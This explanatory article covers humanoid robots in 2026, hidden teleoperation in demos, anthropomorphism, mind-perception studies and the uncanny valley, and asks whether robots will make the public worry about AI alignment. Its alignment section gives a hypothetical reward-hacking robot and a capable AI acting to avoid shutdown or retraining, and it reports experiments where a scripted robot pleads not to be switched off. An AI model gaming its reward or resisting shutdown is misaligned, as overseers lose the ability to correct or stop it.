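# Human-like robots, public attitudes and concern about AI alignment

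## Humanoid robots, alignment and the question that connects them

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. It need not pass for a person, and most humanoids on sale today are obviously machines. An android is a humanoid with skin, hair and a face, designed to pass for a person or come close. Engineers mostly defend the human shape on practical grounds. Factories, hospitals and homes have doors, stairs and shelves sized for human bodies, so a machine of similar build can work there without changes to the building. *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), a guide from the trade site Modern Robotics & A.I., presents this argument and the usual reply that a specialised machine will almost always do an unchanging job more cheaply and reliably.

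How human a robot looks is a matter of degree. *Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on human-robot interaction, lists four things that researchers look at: the surface (skin, hair, eyelashes), the body parts (torso, hands, fingers), the face, and how the robot gets around. Current robots differ widely on all four. Digit, from the American firm Agility Robotics, looks like equipment and carries plastic boxes around warehouses on legs that bend backward like a bird's. The G1, from the Chinese firm Unitree, has human proportions but a blank visor instead of a face. NEO, a household robot from the company 1X, wears a soft knit suit and shoes in neutral colours, and 1X advertises it as "approachable and comfortable to be around". Androids such as the Geminoids are at the lifelike end. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro modelled them on living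 people, including himself.

Physical AI is a wider term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, which includes driverless cars as well as humanoids. Investors and governments now talk about humanoids in these terms, and Lemaignan and colleagues think the word "humanoid" has changed its meaning as a result. Roboticists used it for a shape and the engineering problems that came with it. In public use, it now implies the promise of a general-purpose machine that can do whatever a person can.

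### Where humanoid robotics stands in late 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing very fast from a small base. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the year's total past 38,000, according to the trade site HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The firm counted 16,000 installations in all of 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*).

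The exact figures are uncertain. For the same first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports Counterpoint's number alongside a count of 19,100 from another firm, Smart Analytics Global, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone had shipped over 30,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports a second Chinese industry body's estimate of more than 40,000 from China. The highest estimate is about double the lowest. Even 40,000 robots would be roughly one for every 200,000 people on Earth.

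Chinese manufacturers accounted for more than 97 percent of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year, according to TechNode (2026). Counterpoint's figures show that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 robots in that period and Unitree more than 7,000, together roughly three-quarters of the market. AgiBot's share fell sharply in the third quarter as a third Chinese firm, UBTECH, caught up. American makers are better known than their output would suggest. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Tesla aims to deliver its Optimus robot to outside customers only around the end of 2027. Boston Dynamics, long famous for what Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, calls "unsettling robot videos that go viral", expects to turn to large-scale manufacturing. Prices have fallen sharply. Lemaignan and colleagues note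 that a humanoid might have cost millions of dollars a decade ago. Unitree now lists the G1 at $13,500 and a smaller model at $4,900.

Most of these robots do not yet do what people would ordinarily call work. Entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60 percent of first-half shipments, according to Counterpoint. Guiding and serving visitors accounted for about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 percent, but the difference may lie in the labels, since a robot rented for a stage show is also a commercial robot. Uses were even more concentrated in 2025, with over 85 percent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to the research firm IDC (2026).

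Most of the third-quarter increase came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where people can see the robots. Infox.ru's Russian news report *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives Counterpoint's forecast that AgiBot could have close to 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong parks by the end of the year. It also cites Counterpoint's Ethan Qi, who describes industrial and warehouse use as still mostly experimental. A family on a day out in southern China may well meet a humanoid, while families in Ohio or Leeds have probably seen one only on a screen. What they saw there should be interpreted with some care.

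The reason is remote operation. In many demonstrations, a person with a headset and hand controllers directs the robot's movements. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the small explainer site Token Runner, checked ten videos published by leading makers for any statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos, all from Figure, included an explicit statement, one was partly labelled, five had no such statement, and one had no captions to check. None disclosed a human operator. The sample is tiny, and the lack of a statement doesn't show who was in control, but viewers had no way to tell either. Unitree's launch post for its newest robot had no label and drew 14.7 million impressions.

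NEO is an example of this in a product. Token Runner recounts that when the Wall Street Journal tested the robot in October 2025, an operator in another room of the building was controlling it. 1X says NEO works autonomously by default and that owners can book a 1X staff member to steer it through a chore it does not know. The Robot Report also describes this arrangement. Notebookcheck noted that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. As of 30 November 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. could not confirm that any customer had received one.

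The operators are there partly because recordings of their movements become training data. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee through a robot's arms. It is hard to say how many of the 38,000 depend on people in this way, because Counterpoint sorts shipments by maker and use, not by who controls the robots. Remote control still matters for public opinion, because someone who is impressed or frightened by AI after watching a remotely steered robot fold a shirt has mostly been watching a person's work.

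Humanoid robots can do real work unaided, but only on a narrow range of tasks. Agility Robotics says that Digit has logged more than 65,000 hours at customer sites and moved over 100,000 containers at one warehouse near Atlanta with about 98 percent accuracy, and Figure says an earlier model helped to produce 30,000 cars at a BMW plant. These are the makers' own figures, and each describes only one or two repeated tasks. Unfamiliar places are much harder. In September 2026 Figure tested robots in thirty homes that were new to them, counting any attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Robots whose software had first trained on video of humans succeeded 56 percent of the time, against 9 percent for robots without that training. That is a large improvement in a short time, but the better version still failed in nearly half of its attempts, and Figure itself cautioned that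 it had not solved general humanoid robotics.

Robots look more capable in videos than they are at work, partly because their skills have advanced unevenly. Lemaignan and colleagues write that legged robots have become far better at walking, running and jumping, while handling objects lags well behind. A backflip makes a good video, but loading a stranger's dishwasher is harder for a robot. Viewers who infer all-round competence from a robot's backflip, as they reasonably could from a gymnast's, will be wrong.

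### What alignment means, and what it leaves out

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. For example, a company might train a household robot to keep floors clean by giving it a point whenever its camera shows no dirt. The robot can then score points without getting the floor clean, by sweeping crumbs under the rug or pointing its camera at the ceiling. A robot that learns to do this has a different goal from the one its makers intended, even though no part has broken and nobody has given it a bad order.

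In a weak machine this gap is a nuisance, and the owner switches the machine off. Alignment researchers worry about the same gap in far more capable systems. A system that plans ahead could predict that being switched off or retrained would lower its score, and could act to prevent that. The worst outcome, which researchers call loss of control, is that people can no longer correct or stop the system.

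The same household robot could frighten people in at least three other ways. If a knee motor fails and the robot topples onto a child, that is a mechanical safety failure, as can happen with ladders and lawnmowers. If a burglar hijacks the robot's remote connection and has it unlock the front door, that is misuse, because the robot is serving a human's criminal goal. If a cleaner loses her job because the robot is good at cleaning, alignment has not failed, and a better-aligned robot would have replaced her sooner.

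These fears call for different remedies: sturdier joints and emergency stops for falls, security and criminal law for hijacking, and labour policy for lost work. A person could want all of these without ever wondering whether AI systems will pursue the goals people give them. So a poll can show that the public is nervous about robots without showing which of these things worries them.

Real cases can fall into more than one category. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* explains that humanoids now largely learn to walk in simulation. If a robot falls because of a bad habit it learned there, the fault is partly mechanical and partly a result of what the training rewarded. Misalignment also does not require a body. Writers on AI risk mostly have in mind software that acts through computer networks, and a humanoid running a fixed dance routine can look alarming without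 raising any alignment problem.

### The expectation and its links

Some writers on AI risk, including the alignment researcher Seth Herd, expect visible robots to alarm the public about AI where abstract arguments have not. A strong, clever humanoid robot in the kitchen is much easier for most people to picture than a misaligned program in a data centre. If people see such robots improve quickly, these writers expect them to start asking what goals AI systems really have and who can stop those systems.

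The picture itself is old. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave the world the word "robot" in the 1920s, has humanlike robots destroying civilization, as Lemaignan and colleagues recall. A century of such stories has not been enough to make alignment a leading public cause, so the expectation depends on real machines adding something that fiction could not. Spelled out, it has six links:

1. Human shape: people react to a humanoid differently from the way they react to a robot arm or a dishwasher.
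2. Perceived mind: the shape leads them to credit the machine with intentions, and perhaps feelings.
3. Unease or threat: they find this apparent mind eerie or dangerous, where they might have found it charming.
4. Exposure and accidents: the reaction lasts once robots are a common sight, or a robot hurts someone and revives it.
5. Concern about AI in general: people hold AI responsible, and not just the one robot, its manufacturer or whoever was steering it.
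6. Concern about alignment in particular: they come to worry that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended.

Each of these steps can seem likely even if all six together are unlikely. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold only about 26 percent of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). The 80 percent is only an illustration, but the calculation is a reason not to judge the story by how natural each step feels.

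Perceiving a mind in a robot could instead make people less guarded. Lemaignan and colleagues argue that a humanoid's gaze, tone and gestures often lead people to trust it before it has proved reliable. People may also have reasonable fears about who is using a robot, rather than about the robot itself. Notebookcheck found that many people were uneasy about NEO because a stranger could look into their home through its cameras.

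The expectation could be right even if the evidence for the early links is weak, because a serious accident could frighten people who never saw any mind in the machine, and they might go on to distrust AI in general. But the expectation does require the last link. Alarm about robots could be widespread and lasting, and could produce strict new laws on factory safety, home cameras and jobs, without moving alignment any higher on the public agenda.

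## How a human shape leads people to see a mind

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. People do it with cars that won't start and printers that jam, but more with some things than with others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphize.

One factor is that people know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and they apply that knowledge to objects that resemble humans. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, an account of Epley's work, reports that giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger this. Another factor is the wish to predict and control what a thing will do, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Treating a baffling machine as if it wanted something gives its owner at least a guess about what it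 will do next. The last factor is the wish for company.

All three could apply to NEO, the household robot in the knit suit, on its first day in someone's kitchen. NEO has a head and two arms. When the head turns toward the sink, the owner knows what that movement means in a person, so NEO seems to be looking at the dishes. Then it stops halfway across the floor, holding a cup. She can't inspect its software, but "it's deciding where the cup goes" makes sense of the pause and tells her what to expect. If she lives alone and has spoken to nobody all day, she also has a reason to want somebody there. A robot vacuum that stalled on the same spot would puzzle her just as much, but it would give her less that looks human to work with. (If a 1X employee happens to be steering NEO, there really is a mind behind the pause, but it belongs to a person somewhere else.)

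Experiments support the idea that wanting to predict a thing leads people to see a mind in it. *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, reports five studies in which people anthropomorphized a nonhuman thing more when their wish to understand it was strengthened, for instance by making it seem less predictable. If this idea is right, an owner who learns a robot's habits should see somewhat less of a mind in it, because she no longer needs to imagine a mind to explain what it does.

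Only the knowledge factor depends much on shape, and even there movement can substitute for a human body. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) used an industrial robot arm because it has no humanoid features. Forty students each spent about two minutes sorting screws while the arm leaned over the work, scanned it and nodded. Each student then pressed the off button. All forty anthropomorphized the arm's movement. In one group, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally would, and most students described the robot as if it had died. In the other group, the arm first folded slowly inward, and most students said it had gone to sleep.

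An animator had helped design the arm's gestures to look interested, so an arm welding car doors might not have this effect. But the experiment does show that people don't need a human shape in order to see a mind. Oberlender and Erel also describe earlier research in which people took the opening of an automatic door as a greeting. Well-timed movement can lead people to see a mind on its own, and a humanoid shape adds to that tendency.

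### Two dimensions of a perceived mind

Someone who sees a mind in a robot might think that it can plan, or that it can suffer. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, showed that people judge these two abilities separately. Their online survey had 13 characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, several adults, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and a robot named Kismet. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on a single question, such as which was more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen versions of the survey were about mental capacities, and six were about personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

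The researchers then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across the characters. Characters that scored high on hunger also tended to score high on fear, pain and pleasure. High scores for self-control went with high scores for morality, memory and planning. Two dimensions accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the ratings. Experience, the ability to feel, covered 11 of the 18 capacities and accounted for most of the variation. Agency, the ability to plan and act, covered the other seven.

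Respondents placed Kismet's agency between that of a chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, but its experience at about the level of a dead person (summarised in Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*). The survey's description of Kismet may have raised its agency score. Kismet was a robotic head without a body, and the description, given in Gray and colleagues' supporting material, called it a "sociable" robot that "perceives a variety of natural social signals" and sends "his own signals back". The respondents were volunteers who had found the survey through psychology websites, and 78 percent of them were white.

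Each dimension goes with a different moral response. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated closely with agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated with experience (0.85). The expectation that robots will make people worry about alignment depends mainly on people seeing agency in them. A machine that plans well and feels nothing is close to what alignment researchers have in mind, while one that seems to feel is more likely to get sympathy.

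Newer ratings of real AI systems are lower. Ladak and colleagues recruited 975 American adults, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity, and showed each one pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 entities from a list of 26. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave an adult human an average of about 94 for agency and 97 for experience. None of the 14 AI systems on the list scored as high as an ant on either measure, and participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about as low as a rock's.

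Sophia, Hanson Robotics' humanoid robot with a lifelike face, scored higher on agency than Siri, Alexa or the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and slightly higher than ChatGPT. But the top agency score, 39, went to Cicero, a program without a body that Meta built to play the strategy board game Diplomacy. Its description mentioned negotiation and "deceptive strategies", which probably raised its score. Jennie, a robot puppy, had the top experience score, 17. A human shape seems to raise both scores a little, but a reputation for cunning can raise agency scores as much or more, and a puppy's face and whimper can do the same for experience scores.

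An earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues also describe, gives more support to the idea that a human shape leads people to see a mind. Of the eight AI products it covered, the humanlike Sophia and Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas ranked highest, but participants rated all eight as having less agency than a frog. Those ratings are far below Kismet's in 2007, although the methods differ, since Gray and colleagues asked participants to compare characters and Ladak and colleagues asked them to score each one separately.

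### Which human features matter

To find out how much shape contributes, researchers need to measure how humanlike a robot looks. Elizabeth Phillips, Xuan Zhao, Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle published a tool for this in 2018, the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT). According to Communications of the ACM, they collected photographs of 200 robots and asked 98 people how humanlike each one looked. More than 1,000 other people recorded which of 18 features each robot had, such as eyebrows, fingers, legs or wheels. The team used both sets of answers to build an algorithm that estimates how humanlike a new robot will look, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (indistinguishable from a person).

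Nao, a doll-sized, two-legged robot from the Japanese company SoftBank, scores 45.9, while one of Hiroshi Ishiguro's Geminoids scores 92.6. Both have a head, a face and arms. The gap comes largely from the Geminoid's skin and finely detailed eyes, which Nao lacks. Even adding eyebrows to a robot with a head, face, nose and eyes raises its score from 23.7 to 30.1.

SoftBank objected that hair and eyebrows are features of an android, and that a robot's gestures and speech do more to make it seem human. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist then at the University of Plymouth, pointed out that the raters saw still pictures on a white background, so they could not judge how a robot moves or how big it is. Both points seem fair, since an ABOT score describes only how a robot looks in a photograph. Raters could not tell from a photograph of Nao, for example, that it would barely reach an adult's knee.

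A single score also hides differences that may matter. In a talk announced in Robohub's *What People See in a Robot* (2018), Malle argued that researchers should score body, face and surface separately. The G1, with its blank visor, would presumably score far higher on body than on face.

ABOT has since grown to 251 robots, and Giebeler, Wahn and Wiese (2026) used all of them in *Wall-E vs. Terminator* to study how appearance relates to perceived mind. Three hundred people rated pictures of the robots for agency and experience, with 30 ratings per robot on each dimension. As in the earlier studies, the robots generally scored higher for agency than for experience. Body parts best explained the agency ratings, particularly in combination with facial features. Experience ratings also depended on the body and face, as well as on surface details such as skin.

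People rated more humanlike robots higher on both perceived experience and perceived agency, but neither rating rose steadily. Perceived experience levelled off at medium human-likeness, and perceived agency dipped at around 75 percent human-likeness. Giebeler and colleagues compare this dip to the uncanny valley, the proposed drop in liking for things that look almost human.

*Seeing Minds in Others*, an earlier study, used images ranging from mechanical robots through humanoids to humans, and its results differed from those of Giebeler and colleagues. Perceived mind did not change between the mechanical robot and the humanoid one, and rose only when human features appeared. The disagreement matters because most humanoids on the market have human proportions but look like machines, which puts them in the range where the earlier study found no change. Giebeler and colleagues used a large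 set of real robots, so their result is the safer guide to robots in general, but it would be unwise to assume that two legs and a torso alone lead people to see much more of a mind in a robot.

Eyes may be part of why people see a mind in human-like robots. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, reports on a study in which people were far more likely to think that highly realistic humanoids could act independently and feel emotion if the robots had eyes. If this also holds for less realistic robots, a blank visor removes much of the effect that a human-shaped body might otherwise have.

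### What a body adds to a voice or a screen

All of these ratings come from people looking at pictures. A robot in the same room might affect them more. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with robots on video and with animated characters. When a robot was physically there rather than on a screen, people found it more persuasive, viewed it more positively and performed better. But they responded to a robot on a screen in the same way as to an animated character. Li concluded that people respond to a robot's physical presence rather than to the fact that it has a body.

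Outside a few Chinese parks and shops, most people see humanoids only on a phone, where Li's survey suggests they have about the same social effect as a cartoon. This is a reason to doubt that videos of robots will change minds. But the experiments were not designed to capture viewers' knowledge that a real robot, unlike a cartoon, could one day turn up at work.

Later reviews mostly agree that a robot's physical presence strengthens people's responses. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) cites evidence that people see robots as more trustworthy, helpful and engaging than agents without bodies. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes an experiment by Kwak and colleagues in which children showed far more empathy toward a physical robot than toward its on-screen counterpart. The review concludes that a robot's body can make the same behaviour more persuasive and make it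 look more intentional.

Other results suggest that physical presence does not reliably raise people's ratings of an AI agent. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares an earlier online version of an AI agent's repair task with a physical version, in which people handled real wires, followed spoken instructions and checked whether a lamp was lit. The physical group found the agent as helpful as the online group had, but gave lower ratings for its social presence (4.09, compared with 5.55 online) and for trust and competence (4.87, compared with 5.74). The physical task was also more demanding, and the two groups took part at different times, so the physical setting may not have caused the lower ratings.

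*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that a robot's behaviour, and the way researchers introduced it, changed how much mind people saw in it in a virtual setting but not in a real one. One possible reason is that a person reading about a robot has little other information, while a person standing in front of it can see physical signs that it is a machine, such as cables.

Robots that talk through language models may change how readily people see a mind in them, since until recently a robot's conversation was either scripted or secretly supplied by a person. The clearest evidence so far comes from chatbots. In another study that Ladak and colleagues summarise, Jacobs and colleagues found that people credited ChatGPT with more agency and more experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. A humanoid that spoke as fluently would combine two cues to a mind, but the effects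 may not simply add up, because a robot that speaks like an adult and then drops a cup may seem to have less of a mind than the voice alone.

### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching it off*, measured people's behaviour, which is harder to dismiss than questionnaire answers. Each of 85 participants spent about ten minutes with the robot Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose Nao's replies. Nao was chatty with half the participants, joking and talking about itself, and businesslike with the rest. At the end, a voice over the loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked.

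For 43 of the participants, Nao then played a scripted plea: "No! Please do not switch me off!" It added that it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched it off took an average of 10 seconds to reach for the button after the plea, compared with 4.7 seconds without it.

The robot's earlier manner made no significant difference to how many people left it on, but it did affect how long they hesitated. People waited 14.4 seconds on average after a plea from the businesslike Nao and only 6.2 after one from the chatty Nao, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of a task-focused machine. That would fit the theory that people look for a mind when they can't predict what something will do.

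Some participants said they spared Nao because they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others said they had been given a choice, were curious what it would do next, or were afraid of pressing something wrong. So at most 13 of the 43 spared the robot because they thought it had feelings.

*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes a stricter version of the experiment, run in Hungary. The 106 students, none of whom had dealt with a humanoid robot before, were told to turn Nao off when the task was over. Nao then said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. A third disobeyed the experimenter and left it on. *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024) reports that the share was similar whether students had supervised the robot (34 percent), worked alongside it (29 percent)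 or only talked with it (36 percent). Every student heard the plea, so there was no comparison group in which the robot stayed silent. Still, the experiment shows that the German result was not due to an unusually polite group or a vaguely worded choice.

Neither experiment tested the effect of the human shape, however. Both used only Nao, and neither included a box or a smart speaker making the same plea, so participants may have been responding mostly to the plea's wording. Őrsi and colleagues describe an older experiment by Bartneck and colleagues that offers a loose comparison. It used iCat, a catlike robot, and participants believed that switching it off would erase its memory and personality. They hesitated almost three times as long when iCat had been intelligent and agreeable, but all of them switched it off. The two robots differed in much more than shape, so the contrast is only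 suggestive.

The direction of the effect matters as much as its size for the expectation about alignment. Being able to switch a machine off is the most obvious form of human control, but when Nao resisted being switched off, people mostly reacted with sympathy and confusion. The students who left Nao on noticed its resistance and went along with it, though someone already worried about AI might find the scene sinister.

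### Mistaking a human outline for human ability

People also use the human shape to judge what a robot can do. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, said that when a robot arm performs a dance move, viewers may just find it cool. When a humanoid performs the same move, they assume it can do everything else that a person who dances can do, "which is not true". Hurst added that many start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money. His own company sells humanoids, so he has an interest in discrediting his rivals' videos, but the same assumption could make his own products look more capable than they are.

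This is the same mistake as judging a robot by its backflip, and the knowledge factor in the three-factor theory explains it. A human shape leads people to apply what they know about humans to a robot. That knowledge is accurate about humans but not about robots, since a robot's dance can come from a program that does nothing else.

Hurst's remark is an expert's observation, but researchers are starting to measure the underlying judgement. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoSIP*, added 49 mostly recent robots to ABOT, bringing the total to 300. They also developed a questionnaire on what people, judging only by a robot's looks, believe it can perceive and how they think it can respond to them. Comparing those beliefs with each robot's actual abilities would show how large the error is and which features cause it.

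Watching a robot fail should at least partly correct the error. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on a building site, such as fetching foam bricks. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it failed. After failing, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People then regained about 40 percent of the trust they had lost, although the robot had not become any better at the work. People who know humanoids only from promotional clips rarely see them fail.

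Overestimating robots could make people either more or less concerned about AI. Someone who thinks a dancing humanoid could also run a household may worry sooner about losing control of such machines. The same person may also trust one to look after a toddler, or see it fall over and decide that warnings about dangerous AI were hype.

### How far the experiments reach

The behavioural evidence comes almost entirely from students. The two Nao experiments and the robot-arm experiment tested 231 participants in total, in Germany, Hungary and Israel, and people of other ages and occupations might behave quite differently. Only 43 people in the German study heard Nao's plea, so even among similar students, the true share who would leave the robot on could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 45 percent.

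The encounters were also short, and humanoid robots were new to most participants. A person who would refuse to switch Nao off after ten minutes might do it readily after several months. But familiarity could also strengthen the response. *Responsible Personalisation* cites a longer study by van Maris and colleagues in which participants tended to trust a robot more in later sessions.

Laboratories are also unusually safe. Participants could assume that the experimenter had checked the robot and would step in if something went wrong, and Nao is too small to hurt anyone much. Having a full-sized humanoid refuse to be switched off at home would be a different experience, but an ethics committee would probably not approve an experiment to test it. The researchers also asked participants only about the robot in front of them, so we don't know whether the experience changed their views on AI,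 even among the students who thought they had watched a robot die.

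## Why robots that look almost human can be unsettling

Someone who sees a mind in a robot may find it charming or unsettling. The best-known explanation for the difference is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in a 1970 essay in the journal *Energy*. The essay's authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), presents the idea as a curve on a graph.

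Mori's graph shows how humanlike a thing is on the horizontal axis and how much affinity people feel for it, which can be negative, on the vertical axis. An industrial robot is near the bottom left because it looks little like a person and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up a hill. Beyond the top of that hill, the curve drops steeply into the uncanny valley, then climbs to a second peak, where healthy people are. Mori's example for the bottom of the valley is a realistic prosthetic hand. It looks real at first glance, but anyone who shakes it feels a cold, limp, boneless grip, and their affinity turns to unease.

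Mori expected movement to make the peaks higher and the valley deeper. A switched-off industrial robot is "a greasy machine", but people warm to it a little when its gripper moves with the speed and acceleration of a human hand. A prosthetic hand becomes creepier when it starts to move. The speed of the movement also matters. One robot at the 1970 world exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face to make it smile, and at half speed the smile looked sinister. Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, not the second. He suggested a carved wooden hand as a model, with beautiful curves but no fingerprints.

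He offered no data for this. He placed items on the graph according to his own impressions, and ended by calling for someone to map the valley accurately. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson objects in *No Place for Robots* that the idea has since come to be treated almost as a natural law, after appearing in more than ten thousand English-language articles and chapters.

### Testing the curve

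A good test of this theory needs many robots, ranging from machine-like to human-like. *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?* in Discover Magazine describes one such test, published in 2016 by biostatistician Maya Mathur and physiologist David Reichling. To avoid picking robots that suited the theory, they searched Google Images for phrases such as "robot face" and took the first 80 pictures that met their rules, which excluded toys, copies of famous people and robots not meant to interact with humans. One group of online participants rated how mechanical or human each face looked. A separate group of 342 rated how friendly or creepy it would be to deal with each robot in everyday life. The researchers used separate groups so that participants couldn't guess the two ratings would be compared.

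As robot faces became more human, people liked them more at first, then liking fell well below neutral before recovering for the most human faces. Mathur and Reichling found a nearly identical pattern when they used only faces that showed little emotion.

Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over “Uncanny Valley”* also describes a game that tested whether people would act on their dislike. Each player chose how much imaginary money to send to a robot whose face was on the screen. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the robot supposedly decided how much to send back. A player who sent $10 would give the robot $30 and might get back half of it, or nothing. Players expected a real bonus for doing well, so it made sense to send money only to a robot that seemed trustworthy.

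Players sent less money to robots that looked partly human than to mechanical-looking ones, and the most to those that looked most human. But this dip disappeared when the researchers considered only unemotional faces. It also did not appear in a digitally edited series of faces, although the dip in liking did. So people consistently found some partly human-looking robots unpleasant, but did not consistently treat them as less trustworthy.

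Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, repeated the ratings with 182 faces, 60 of which belonged to real people. The 358 participants came from six colleges and universities in four countries and were 21.5 years old on average. On a scale from −100 to 100, liking peaked at −18 among the most mechanical faces, fell to −67, then rose to 60 for faces almost indistinguishable from a human's. The ratings formed a valley, but the first peak was below zero, so people mildly disliked even the plainly mechanical robots. The lowest point was at faces about 38 percent of the way from machine to human, much closer to the machine end than Mori had drawn it.

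Kim, de Visser and Phillips (2022), in *Two uncanny valleys*, looked at the full range of real humanlike robots and found that they put people off at two separate levels of human likeness, the classic one where robots look almost human and a second, moderate one.

Someone who rates a robot as creepy might just be repeating what people generally say about robots. In *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces* (2025), Yamaguchi used reaction times to avoid this problem. He first confirmed the uncanny valley in ratings from 207 people. He then had other participants sort words such as "happy" or "agony" as positive or negative, briefly showing one of 50 robot faces before each word. A face that people dislike should make them slower to sort pleasant words and faster to sort unpleasant ones. The reaction times also showed an uncanny valley, both in this task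 and in one where participants pressed the same key for robots as for pleasant or unpleasant words.

In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) pooled 247 results from 72 studies of robots, animated characters and altered faces. The average effect was large, at 1.01 standard deviations, which means that about 84 percent of ratings of the better-liked figure would be above the average rating of the uncanny one. However, small studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because small studies that found nothing were less likely to be published. When Diel and colleagues removed the least precise 27 percent of results, the average fell to 0.68.

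That average combines two comparisons. The effect was 1.34 when the uncanny figure was compared with something more human, and only 0.64 when compared with something less human. It is unsurprising that people prefer a person to a flawed imitation of one. Mori's more interesting claim is that they also prefer an obvious machine to the imitation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only three of the studies that used existing robots or characters chose their pictures to a common standard. Their average effect was 0.82, but with so few results the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 1.77.

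### Why a partly human face might repel people

One long-standing explanation is that people quickly sort what they see into human and not human, and dislike whatever is hard to sort. If so, they should most dislike the faces that are hardest to classify. Mathur and colleagues tested this by asking participants to click "robot" or "human" as fast as they could while software tracked the mouse, since a hesitant person's cursor tends to wander between the two buttons.

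Participants were evenly split on whether a face was robot or human when it was about 71 percent of the way from machine to human, far from the low point in liking at 38 percent. They almost always classified the most disliked faces as robots. By the main measures, confusion explained at most 8 percent of the link between human likeness and liking, and the margin of error included zero. Strait and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, attribute a larger role to category uncertainty. They showed 72 people pictures of 60 robots and humans and found that both ambiguous figures and figures with atypical features provoked aversion.

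A face can be easy to classify and still have parts that don't match, such as mechanical eyes in soft, lifelike skin. If mismatched features cause the unease, this face should bother people more than one that looks equally human overall but is moderately realistic throughout. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, tested this idea on 548 people by varying the realism of the eyes, eyelashes and mouth separately from that of the skin, nose and eyebrows. The images ranged from computer-animated to real. Mixing levels of realism strengthened the uncanny valley effect, but making faces harder to classify did not. Together with the mouse-tracking result, this makes mismatch the better-supported of the two explanations.

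Looks can also clash with movement. According to the prediction-error account, the brain constantly predicts what it will see next, and a human appearance leads it to expect human movement. An android that turns its head in jerks violates that prediction. If this account is right, a real person who moves like a robot should be able to unsettle people too. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* gives the example of a street performer, painted gold, who moves this way.

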